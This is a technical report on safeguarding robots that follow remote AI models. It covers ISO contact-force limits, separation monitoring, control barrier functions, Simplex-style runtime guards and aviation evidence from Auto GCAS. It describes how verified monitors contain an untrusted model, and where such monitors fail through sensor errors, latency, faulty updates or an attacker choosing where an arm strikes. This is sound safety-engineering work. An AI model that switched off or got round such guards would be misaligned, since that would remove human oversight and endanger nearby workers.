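Cameras can already serve as safety devices. ISO 13855 lists two kinds, one that compares the scene with a reference pattern and one that measures distance with stereo vision. It lists no category for detectors that rely on a trained neural network.

It is hard to show what a neural network that detects people will miss. ISO 13855 defines detection capability as the ability to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. For a light curtain, the test piece can be a rod of a set diameter, and anything thicker will also break a beam. No equivalent test piece exists for a neural network, because a network that detects one person standing in good light may still miss another who is crouching in a reflective jacket.

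*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a person detector on two inexpensive computer boards that monitor each other. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to get from image to decision, and 58 milliseconds at worst, over 10,000 cycles in three scenes. This is fast enough for an onboard check and supports the paper's claim that small boards can respond within a predictable time. The paper presents the design as a path towards PL d but does not claim certification.

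The paper does not report how often the detector missed a person. A second board helps if the first one breaks, but if both run the same network on similar images, both are likely to miss the same person, which is a common-cause failure. The system also took about 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault, a delay chosen to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time, during which the robot depends on the other board to detect them.

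Testing alone could hardly close the gap. A detector would have to run for about 3 million hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d. The 10,000 cycles would take about six minutes if run one after another. The whole example fleet would need nine months to reach 3 million hours, and a new version of the network would restart the count. A missed person would count as a systematic failure, which PL d's hourly rate does not cover, but the comparison shows how much evidence a similar level of confidence would take.

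The paper also illustrates a risk in using language models to write safety rules. At the design stage, Huang and colleagues had a language model extract a distance rule from ISO 13849-1, subject to checks by engineers. The rule multiplies the highest approach speed by the signal delay, then adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the example arm with a 58-millisecond delay, this gives 0.34 m, while the terms S_h, S_r and S_s of ISO/TS 15066 give 0.67 m before any allowance for reach or uncertainty. The rule's distance is shorter mainly because the extra half of the braking distance is too small to cover how far a person walks while the arm brakes.

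*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that when a robot can't detect where people are, the integrator usually sets one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at that workplace. Developers keep working on systems that locate each person's body because these could let the robot move faster whenever everyone is far enough away.

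### A controller with the separation rule built in

A conventional separation monitor slows the arm along its planned path but does not steer it around anyone. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built the separation rule into the controller that calculates the arm's movements. A control barrier function is a formula whose value must stay at or above zero for the robot to count as safe. Theirs is:

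h = d_min − C

Here d_min is the closest the person and the robot would get if the robot started an emergency stop now, and C is a minimum distance of 0.25 m. To predict d_min, the controller uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a braking rate of 2.5 m/s². It repeats the calculation 500 times a second for pairs of points on the person and the robot, and chooses joint accelerations that should keep h from falling below zero.

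Parma and colleagues compared three controllers on the same pick-and-place task, using the same recording of human movement. The baseline applied the speed formula given above, assuming a constant walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Method I used the barrier function and let the robot leave the planned path freely. Method II also used the barrier function, but it kept the robot within a set deviation from the path and could slow it down along the way. Each simulation covered 15,000 seconds (about 4.2 hours).

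| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Method I | 994 | 62.91% | Not applicable |
| Method II | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The baseline took about six minutes per lap, and Method II took about 19 seconds. Method I was even faster, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace. In simulation, Method II's average path error was 1.4 cm, compared with 3.8 cm for Method I. On a real UR10e arm from Universal Robots, Method II's average error was about half of Method I's.

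Even the baseline adjusts its speed to the person's distance, so all three controllers use dynamic separation. Most of the measured gain therefore came from predicting the person's movement and allowing small detours. With a fixed zone sized for full speed, the arm would have stopped in many positions where the baseline only slowed it, and would probably have completed no more than 41 laps. Method II still missed 7% of its waypoints, which may be too many for an assembly task.

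The safety evidence is weaker than the productivity evidence. Parma and colleagues write that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but their recording from the real arm shows that it was sometimes still moving towards the person when the separation was below the permitted minimum. The person had approached faster than predicted, and the arm could not reverse at once. They suggest a larger C, which would lose some of the gain in speed. A barrier function can guarantee safety only while the motors are strong enough to carry out the movement it requires and the measurements of the person are correct.

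The software also failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of its cycles and repeated its previous command instead. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about seven times an hour on each robot. A single repeated command lasts only 2 milliseconds and is unlikely to matter, but a safety function with a Performance Level would need a proven response to every such case. The controller ran in Python on a desktop processor, located the person with a commercial stereo camera, and checked the position with a radar sensor. With a remote model, this controller would reduce the number of stops, but a safety controller with its own certified sensors would still have to monitor the distance separately.

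## How hard may a robot touch a person?

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving arm away from people, which rules out jobs where a person and a robot work on the same part at the same time. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists these limits for each region of the body. An integrator converts them into a speed limit, which a safety controller can enforce without information about the remote model's task.

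### Clamping and blows

Contact is quasi-static when the robot clamps part of the body, for example a hand against a table, and keeps pressing. It is transient when the robot strikes a body part that can move away. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO/TS 15066 counts contacts of less than half a second as transient and permits at least twice as much force for them, because tissue tolerates short loads better. For both the chest and the hand, the limit is 140 N for clamping, about the weight of a 14 kg object, and 280 N for a blow.

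The specification is ambiguous about a hand that the robot traps briefly and then releases. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how readings of the specification affect risk assessment, compares two of the specification's definitions. One calls any contact with a trapped body part quasi-static, while the other also requires the pressure to last for an extended time. The limit for the briefly trapped hand is 140 N under the first definition and 280 N under the second, so two competent integrators could choose speeds that differ by a factor of two.

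ISO/TS 15066 also gives each body region a stiffness and an effective mass, the mass that takes part in the collision. Zanella and colleagues note that a forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull it away from the impact.

### Where the limits come from

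The limits aim to prevent pain as well as injury, and researchers can measure the onset of pain without harming anyone. In the best-known measurements, the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine pressed a probe against 29 sites on the body with steadily increasing force, and pressure-sensitive film recorded the pressure. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the subjects pressed a button when it began to hurt.

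DGUV's summary of the project reports three rounds of measurements and large differences between people. The committees had to choose single values from this wide range, so a contact within the limits may still hurt someone who is more sensitive than most.

The probe in the Mainz tests was a flat piece of metal with an area of 1.4 cm² and slightly rounded edges, and it pressed slowly. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* therefore restricts the resulting pressure limits to cases where a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps someone.

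The force limits have a weaker basis. According to a later research report from DGUV, the existing limits came from a literature survey and nobody had verified them in experiments with human subjects. The report probably means the force limits, since this can hardly be true of the pressure limits from Mainz. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, explains that ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits for blows by multiplying the clamping limits by a scaling factor. The institute looked for studies that measured blows directly and found too few to set limits from.

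Fraunhofer then ran its own tests, in which a pendulum struck volunteers with increasing energy until they felt slight pain. The pendulum and clamping tests together covered more than 100 people and produced new limits for all 29 body sites. In its report, DGUV calls these limits promising successors to the existing ones.

Other experiments roughly support the doubling for blows. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in pinching. Its own trial covered only two body sites on 37 adults aged 19 to 32. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 15 sites with a purpose-built collision device, but all 90 subjects were Korean men. The researchers also had to assume that pain begins before mild injury.

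In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed probes of three sizes against volunteers to find out how pain depends on contact area. They want to build a dummy that detects painful contact, so that integrators can test robots without human subjects.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass m_R, the body part has mass m_H, and the spring has the tissue's stiffness k. The robot hits a stationary person at speed v.

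The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is m_R × v ÷ (m_R + m_H) because momentum stays constant. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then is ½ × μ × v², where:

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

This energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

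The specification estimates m_R as the payload plus half the moving mass of the arm. For the example arm, this is 5 + 20 ÷ 2 = 15 kg. If the person's hand or chest can't move away, m_H is effectively infinite and μ equals m_R.

| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blow to the chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Blow to the hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
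| Trapped hand, first peak counted as a blow | 280 N | 75 N/mm | Cannot move | 0.26 m/s |
| Trapped hand, counted as clamping | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Cannot move | 0.13 m/s |

A robot may hit a free hand at 1.35 m/s because the hand is light and moves away. If a table is behind the hand, the permitted speed falls to a tenth of that. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates the same limit, 0.13 m/s, for a Universal Robots arm that descends towards a table and may trap the operator's hand. Zanella and colleagues point out that the collision model in ISO/TS 15066 does not treat the trapped case separately, and they recommend the stricter formula wherever the body part can't recoil.

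The integrator has to base the speed limit on the worst contact possible at that workplace. The 1.0 m/s limit from the earlier examples is too high, because a blow to the chest at that speed would reach about 520 N. The limit also needs a margin, because under the bad command described earlier, the arm gains 0.2 m/s before its brakes act. To protect the chest, the integrator would have to set the limit at 0.34 m/s.

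No speed limit can guarantee that the arm stays within 0.13 m/s under the same command, because even with a limit of zero it would reach 0.2 m/s before braking. A hand trapped at that moment would feel about 210 N. A layout without gaps that could trap a hand would avoid the problem, as would a drive that can't accelerate the arm so quickly.

The estimate of m_R is also approximate, because the true effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. For example, a fully stretched arm hardly yields to a push along its length, because no joint can turn in that direction. Zanella and colleagues report that the standard's estimate is often too cautious but can be too low in some postures, which makes the calculated speed unsafe. If the effective mass were very large, the limit for the chest would drop from 0.54 to 0.28 m/s. The lower limit is more realistic for a heavy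 mobile robot that drives into someone with its arm stretched out in front.

Power and force limiting slows the arm even when nobody is nearby. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that use separation monitoring while people are far away and switch to force limiting when they come close. The arm could then move at 1.0 m/s in an empty room, but if the sensors missed someone, it would hit them with the full 520 N.

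### What the 2025 standard kept and changed

According to Zanella and colleagues, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 adopted the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged, so the newer Fraunhofer limits did not replace them. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the standard, labels Annex M as informative, meaning it offers guidance, unlike the binding annex on separation distances. An integrator could therefore in principle justify different contact limits.

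The standard also dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application, meaning the arm together with its tool, workpiece and program, can count as collaborative. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots illustrates the reason by asking whether a force-limited arm would be acceptable if it handled a knife.

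The new edition of Part 1 requires the weakest robots, Class I, to be physically unable to exceed certain limits, without relying on any safety function. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists these limits as a moving mass of 10 kg, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a force of 50 N. No command from a remote model could make such an arm press harder, and an intruder could not raise the limits by changing a setting.

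A Class I robot's safety functions need only Performance Level b, because less depends on them. Its 50 N limit applies to pressing, and a blow can exceed it. By the contact formula, a 10 kg arm without a payload would hit a chest with about 83 N at its top speed, well below 280 N. The example arm is too heavy for Class I, so it depends on its safety controller.

### How a robot senses contact

Most robot arms estimate contact force from the current in their motors. The controller calculates each motor's torque from its current, subtracts the torque predicted for the movement, and counts the rest as contact. Gear friction makes this estimate less accurate. A friction error of 10 newton-metres at the shoulder would put the estimated force off by 10 N for a contact 1 m from the joint, but by 50 N for one 20 cm away.

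Some arms have torque sensors on the output side of the gears, which avoids most of the friction error. Others have a skin that detects touch directly. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) examines such skins alongside passive padding, which has no sensors and only cushions the impact. If a pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm covers the example arm, the pad and hand together are a quarter as stiff as the hand alone, so the permitted speed for a trapped hand doubles from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. The pad must be thick enough to compress by nearly 6 mm.

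A sensor reacts too late to soften the first peak of most blows, so the speed limit has to keep that peak low. In the spring model, the force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, and the force on a chest after about 33. The example arm needs 20 milliseconds to start braking, which is too late for the hand, and braking slows it by only 0.05 m/s before the force on the chest peaks. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* also notes that stopping on contact mainly reduces the clamping force that follows the first peak.

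### Measuring the force on site

Because the formula is approximate, integrators also measure the force at the finished workplace. They put a device with a spring and a force sensor where the robot could hit someone, let the robot run into it, and compare the readings with the limits. The spring does not always match the stiffness of the body region, so DGUV offers a table for converting the results. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) describes the test methods but does not cover friction or shearing, such as when a tool drags across the skin.

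This test is still necessary when the arm is force-limited. StandICT.eu's summary of an American technical report on such measurements warns that the arm is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of the application.

Arms that follow a remote model are harder to test than arms with a fixed program. A fixed program repeats the same path, so an integrator can find the places where the arm might hit or trap someone and measure there. A vision-language-action model (VLA) may generate a new path every time, and after a bad update it may generate one that nobody considered. The integrator therefore needs to test the worst postures within the arm's permitted zone, at the highest speed the safety controller allows. Passing only at the usual working speed shows little about how the arm would behave under a bad command.

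### Sharp tools and unknown loads

A force limit protects people only if the contact area is large enough. A 280 N blow over 4 cm² produces 70 N/cm². The same blow from a screwdriver with a 5 by 1 mm tip produces 5,600 N/cm². Ferraro and colleagues describe 100 N/cm² as below the onset of pain. To stay within that pressure, the screwdriver could press with only 5 N, so the arm would have to move at about 1 cm/s, which is too slow for nearly any job.

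The safety controller normally can't tell what the gripper is holding, so the speed limit stays the same if a remote model has the robot pick up a screwdriver instead of a sponge. The controller could adapt only if the robot had a safety-rated way of identifying the tool. Alternatively, the integrator could keep sharp objects out of reach. Tools and materials can also harm people in ways other than contact force, and those hazards need other safeguards.

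An unreported payload makes the speed limit too high and a collision harder than intended. Suppose the example arm carries 5 kg, but the controller and the integrator both assume an empty gripper. The integrator would have allowed 0.63 m/s instead of 0.54 m/s, and a blow to the chest would reach about 327 N.

The load also distorts the force estimate. With the arm stretched out horizontally, the 5 kg load pulls the tool down with 49 N. A hand trapped underneath pushes the tool up, so the two forces partly cancel in the motor readings. When the controller calculates a contact force of 140 N, the real force is 189 N.

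ISO 10218-2:2025 has a separate clause on payload settings. If the remote model sends the payload setting with each movement command, a wrong value weakens the safety layer's check on the model's own commands, and the layer is no longer independent of the model.

### Repeated and deliberate contact

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 assume that contact is occasional. According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, the specification aims to prevent pain and injury when incidental contact occurs. The definition of force limiting is somewhat broader and covers "intentional or incidental contact", according to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023). A worker who pushes the arm aside is making intentional contact, but an arm that seeks out a person and hits them repeatedly is a different case. The Mainz study took three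 readings at each site, so it can't show the effect of a fiftieth blow to the same spot.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on machinery in general, sets force limits according to how often a person is hit. It permits impacts of up to 44 N at any frequency, and up to 120 N if the same person receives no more than one such impact a day. The table converts these limits into speeds for the example arm, using the same contact formula.

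| Limit for a blow | Chest | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066: 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Draft, at most once a day: 120 N | 0.23 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| Draft, any frequency: 44 N | 0.08 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

The comparison is rough. The draft's force values match its pressure limits for a contact area of only 0.8 cm², so it may permit more force from a broad, blunt surface. ISO also sent the draft back to committee after voting closed in September 2025, so the values may change. Still, a large gap between the limits for rare and frequent contact is plausible, since contact in the once-a-day group may cause minor bruising, according to the draft.

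With a bad model, contact may no longer be rare. If a faulty update made the example arm swing into a worker's chest at 0.5 m/s every ten seconds, each blow would reach about 260 N, which is within the limit for a single blow. But the blows could continue until the worker moved away or someone pressed the emergency stop. If many robots shared the fault, the number of contacts would rise with the number of robots.

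An attacker could also choose where the arm strikes. The draft report covers the body only up to the shoulders and requires designers to prevent contact above them. A speed limit calculated for the chest may not protect the face or throat. If the arm can reach head height, a virtual wall that keeps it lower would protect people who are standing, but not someone who bends down.

Both the draft and the force measurements also leave out what happens after the contact. For example, a 200 N push that causes no pain could still knock someone off a ladder.

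After an unexpected contact, a safety controller could hold the arm still until a person on site released it, and refuse any restart command from the server. This would limit a bad model to one blow per release, though the robot would lose some working time whenever the controller mistook friction or a heavy crate for a person.

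## How can a simple controller guard a complex one?

Fixed limits on speed and force have to suit the worst case, even when the robot is far from any hazard. A base driving at 1.5 m/s is harmless in an empty hall but dangerous 20 cm from a wall. Runtime assurance accounts for this difference by monitoring the untrusted controller, here the remote model, during operation and switching to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. The remote model may command any movement from which the verified controller could still bring the robot to a safe state.

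### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described the basic design, called Simplex, in the mid-1990s. An untrusted controller does the work, a verified backup controller only keeps the system safe, and a decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors. A 1998 paper that Sha co-wrote applied Simplex to upgrading control software on systems that keep running. A robot fleet is in a similar situation when its remote model changes overnight.

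On the example robot, the remote model sends acceleration commands for the base, and the backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². The decision module compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the base's stopping distance.

Only the backup and the decision module need a proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that this proof does not get harder as the untrusted controller becomes more complex and remains valid when that controller changes. An operator who receives a new model every week could therefore keep the same guard.

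Hobbs and colleagues also describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outside users upload programs to drive a group of small wheeled robots. Checking every program in advance would take the operators too long, so they treat each one as a black box and use a filter to correct any movement that would make two robots collide.

The same tutorial warns against using runtime assurance everywhere. A guard adds cost, parts that can fail and ways to attack the system. If a simple controller can do the whole job, engineers should verify that controller and leave out the guard.

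### The safe set

A robot can obey a safety rule now and still be certain to break it a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can still avoid harm.

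For the example base, the rule is that the distance d to the obstacle stays above zero. At speed v and braking rate a, the base needs v² ÷ 2a to stop, so the safe set contains all states in which the following value is at least zero:

h = d − v² ÷ (2a)

At 1.5 m/s, the braking distance is 0.28 m. If the decision module hands control to the backup 0.28 m from the obstacle, the base stops just in front of it. If the module switches at 0.20 m instead, the base hits the obstacle at 0.81 m/s, even though the brakes work perfectly and nothing had gone wrong by the time of the switch.

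The safe set depends on the backup as well as on the obstacle. With brakes half as strong, the base would need 0.56 m to stop, and many previously safe states would no longer be safe. The backup must also end in a condition the robot can hold indefinitely. A wheeled base can stand still, but an aircraft has to circle, and some other robots can't safely stop either.

### Switching

A decision module checks the robot at intervals, so it must predict the robot's state at the next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second, the base is moving at 1.5 m/s, and the model requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². By the next check, the base will have travelled 0.16 m and reached 1.7 m/s, and it will need another 0.36 m to stop. The module must therefore refuse the request if the obstacle is closer than 0.52 m. If the request were to hold 1.5 m/s, 0.43 m would be enough.

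The module can test this in two ways. An explicit guard uses a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand, like the formula for h. An implicit guard simulates the backup manoeuvre at every check and tests where it ends. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the implicit method works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead it simulates.

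An unlatched guard abruptly returns control to the model once braking has slowed the base and the state is well inside the safe set again. If the model still commanded the base to drive into the wall, the base would lurch forward and brake several times a second. A latched guard keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person resetting it. Latching suits a robot under a faulty model, because there is no reason to expect the model's next command to be better.

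### Correcting the command with a barrier function

A safety filter can avoid the lurching by changing the model's command only as much as necessary. Parma and colleagues' controller for keeping distance from people did this with a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the general method, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). The method combines a safety condition with the controller's performance goals in one calculation, which the controller repeats as the system moves.

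The safety condition limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h + γ × h ≥ 0

The designer chooses the barrier gain γ. Far from the obstacle, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

For the example base, let u be the acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the braking distance grows at rate v × u ÷ a. The condition becomes:

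−v − v × u ÷ a + γ × h ≥ 0

Solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

u_max = a × (γ × h ÷ v − 1)

The table uses a speed of 1.5 m/s, a braking rate of 4 m/s² and a gain of 2.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 0.92 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 1.03 m | 0.75 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 0.60 m | 0.32 m | −2.3 m/s² |
| 0.28 m | 0 | −4.0 m/s² (full braking) |

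At 1.2 m the base may still accelerate at 0.9 m/s². The filter passes a 0.5 m/s² command from the model unchanged but reduces a 2 m/s² command to 0.9 m/s². At 0.6 m the base must brake at 2.3 m/s² or harder. It would reach that point at full speed only if the obstacle had just appeared, since otherwise the filter would have begun slowing it at 1.03 m.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

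minimise (u − u_model)², subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the motors

With one motor, the solver returns the model's request if it is permitted, or the nearest permitted value if it isn't. An arm has several joints, so many combinations of movements may satisfy the condition, and the solver picks the one closest to the request. Engineers call this problem a quadratic program because it minimises a squared difference under linear conditions. Computers can solve small quadratic programs very quickly.

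The gain sets how early the filter intervenes. With a gain of 1, the base could hold 1.5 m/s until it was 1.78 m from the obstacle. Raising the gain to 5 would let it hold that speed until it was 0.58 m away, but it would then have to brake more sharply.

A barrier function must also leave the filter at least one permitted command. The formula for h does this, because full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more. The distance alone, h = d, would not work, because it shrinks at rate v whatever the motors do at that instant. The condition would then not contain u, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the theory to constraints of this kind and to motors with limited strength.

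Filters of this type can also leave a robot stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that the filter's correction can create unintended resting points. For example, if a pallet stands directly between the base and its goal, the model may keep sending forward commands while the filter keeps cancelling them. The base is then safe but blocks the aisle until the model plans a detour or someone moves the pallet.

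### Checking the stop before each movement

A third kind of guard releases a movement only after checking that the robot could still stop safely at the end of it. The check relies on reachability analysis, which calculates all the places that a robot or a person could get to within a given time. In machine learning, such a guard is often called a shield. A shield for the example robot could work as follows:

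1. The model proposes a movement for the next 0.1 seconds.
2. The shield predicts the robot's path through that movement and a full stop after it.
3. It calculates everywhere a person could be by the time the robot stands still.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, it releases the movement and stores the stop. If they overlap, it discards the movement and carries out the stop it stored one step earlier.

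The stored stop has already passed the check, so the robot can always stop safely if it could at the start. The table applies this procedure to the base moving at 1.5 m/s and a person who may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s, with no allowance for measurement errors.

| Proposed movement | Robot's travel until standstill | Person's travel in that time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.52 m | 0.84 m | 1.36 m |
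| Hold speed | 0.43 m | 0.76 m | 1.19 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.35 m | 0.68 m | 1.03 m |

If the person is 1.1 m away, the shield allows only the braking movement. This gives the same guarantee as speed and separation monitoring, so a person can still walk into a stationary robot.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff seek this kind of guarantee for robot arms that learn by trial and error and work near people. Hobbs and colleagues point out that rewarding a robot for safe behaviour does not guarantee that it will behave safely in operation, so a shield is useful during such training.

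The program that plans the stop doesn't have to be trustworthy either. Hobbs and colleagues explain that even a neural network can propose stopping manoeuvres if a verified monitor checks each one. If the network fails to find a manoeuvre that passes the check, the robot follows the last one that did.

Such a check can miss obstacles if it tests the predicted path only at separate moments. At 1.5 m/s, points 0.1 seconds apart are 15 cm apart on the floor, and a thin table leg could stand between two of them. The shield therefore needs shorter time steps or an extra margin around the robot.

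Reachability can also work backwards from the collision. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the best-known method of this type, calculates every state from which a collision is unavoidable even with the best possible response. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, but the usual calculation covers a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the base's position and speed make 10,000 grid points, while the six angles and six speeds of a six-joint arm make 10²⁴. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) reports that neural networks and other learning methods have made the calculation possible for larger systems. However, a network that approximates the safe set can be wrong, so its answers need a separate check.

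According to *Safety with Agency* (2025), *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, analyses barrier functions, reachability and several related methods in a single framework. These methods all monitor the robot and adjust planned actions that could lead to a catastrophic failure. They differ mainly in how they find the safe set and how strongly they intervene.

### Evidence from aviation

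The best operational evidence comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. It is an implicit Simplex design with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path comes within a buffer of the terrain, the system rolls an F-16's wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot regains control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

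Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. The aircraft's automatic safety system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots since 2014, though the latest confirmed case in its count is from July 2020. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) gives 11 F-16s and quotes an official who says 15 people were saved, which may include pilots of another fighter, the F-22. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain, which Auto GCAS is designed to prevent.

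Whether an activation counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. The system activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the software, counts one. The EurAsian Times attributes the difference to the available data and to different software versions. In one incident, the system took control during a dive at 4,520 feet above the sea, and the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

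These counts also leave out any crashes the system should have prevented but didn't, so they can't give a success rate. The test programme provides better evidence, with Air Combat Command reporting 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the failure rate per activation is below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98% but don't define it, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

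Concern about nuisance activations strongly influenced the design. The developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and only then "prevent collisions". To find out when pilots would consider an activation unnecessary, researchers in a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The developers then decided that an activation within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment to recover would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues give no rate of nuisance activations in service.

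Two features of Auto GCAS would be wrong for a robot under a remote model. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, which helped them trust it, but a remote model must not be able to do either to its guard. Auto GCAS also does not activate if a supporting subsystem has failed, because a pilot is normally there to fly the aircraft. If a robot's guard loses its sensors, it should stop the robot, because otherwise only the untrusted model is left in control.

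Weber reports plans to protect more than 3,200 F-35 fighters with the system. The US Navy will also begin installing it on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Civil aviation has a related system with a much shorter record. Garmin's Autoland takes over when a pilot stops responding and lands the aircraft at a nearby airport. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, that emergency occurred in December 2025, when a Beechcraft Super King Air lost cabin pressure and air traffic control could not reach the two pilots. The system landed the aircraft near Denver. The owner said the pilots had been ready to take over if it malfunctioned. One success out of one is statistically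 compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, so confidence in Autoland has to come from its certification and testing.

### ASTM F3269

Commercial aviation requires evidence that catastrophic failures have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. That is a thousandth of the highest rate that Performance Level d (PL d) permits. Nobody can test a neural network long enough to show this directly, so engineers needed another way to get approval.

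ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, sets out how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft function that is too complex to verify. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft and used the Simplex architecture. The monitor, the switch and the recovery functions must be verified, while the complex function can remain unverified. Hobbs and colleagues report that the 2021 edition also allows other kinds of filter, and its title refers to aircraft in general.

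The standard allows several recovery functions side by side, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of a forbidden zone. Separate functions are easier to verify and replace, but two of them may command different manoeuvres at once. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might climb away from the ground and cross into the forbidden zone. A single integrated function could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take more time and money to develop.

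Guards can also check commands at several levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with separate checks on its mission, route, guidance and stability. On the example robot, one guard could check the goal "drive to shelf 12", another the planned path, and a third the acceleration. A maker could borrow these structures, but F3269 is an aircraft standard, and following it does not establish a Performance Level for a warehouse robot's guard.

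### What the proofs assume

Each of these guards comes with a proof that the robot will stay in its safe set if certain assumptions hold about its measured state, the model of its motion, and the disturbances acting on it. The following examples use a switching guard that brakes the base from 1.5 m/s at the last safe moment.

If the distance sensor reads 10 cm too high, the guard brakes at a reading of 0.28 m when the real distance is 0.18 m, and the base hits the obstacle at 0.89 m/s. A barrier function would use the same wrong distance, and a shield would approve a stop that ends in a collision. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10 cm, they can subtract 10 cm from every reading, but this doesn't help if the reading freezes.

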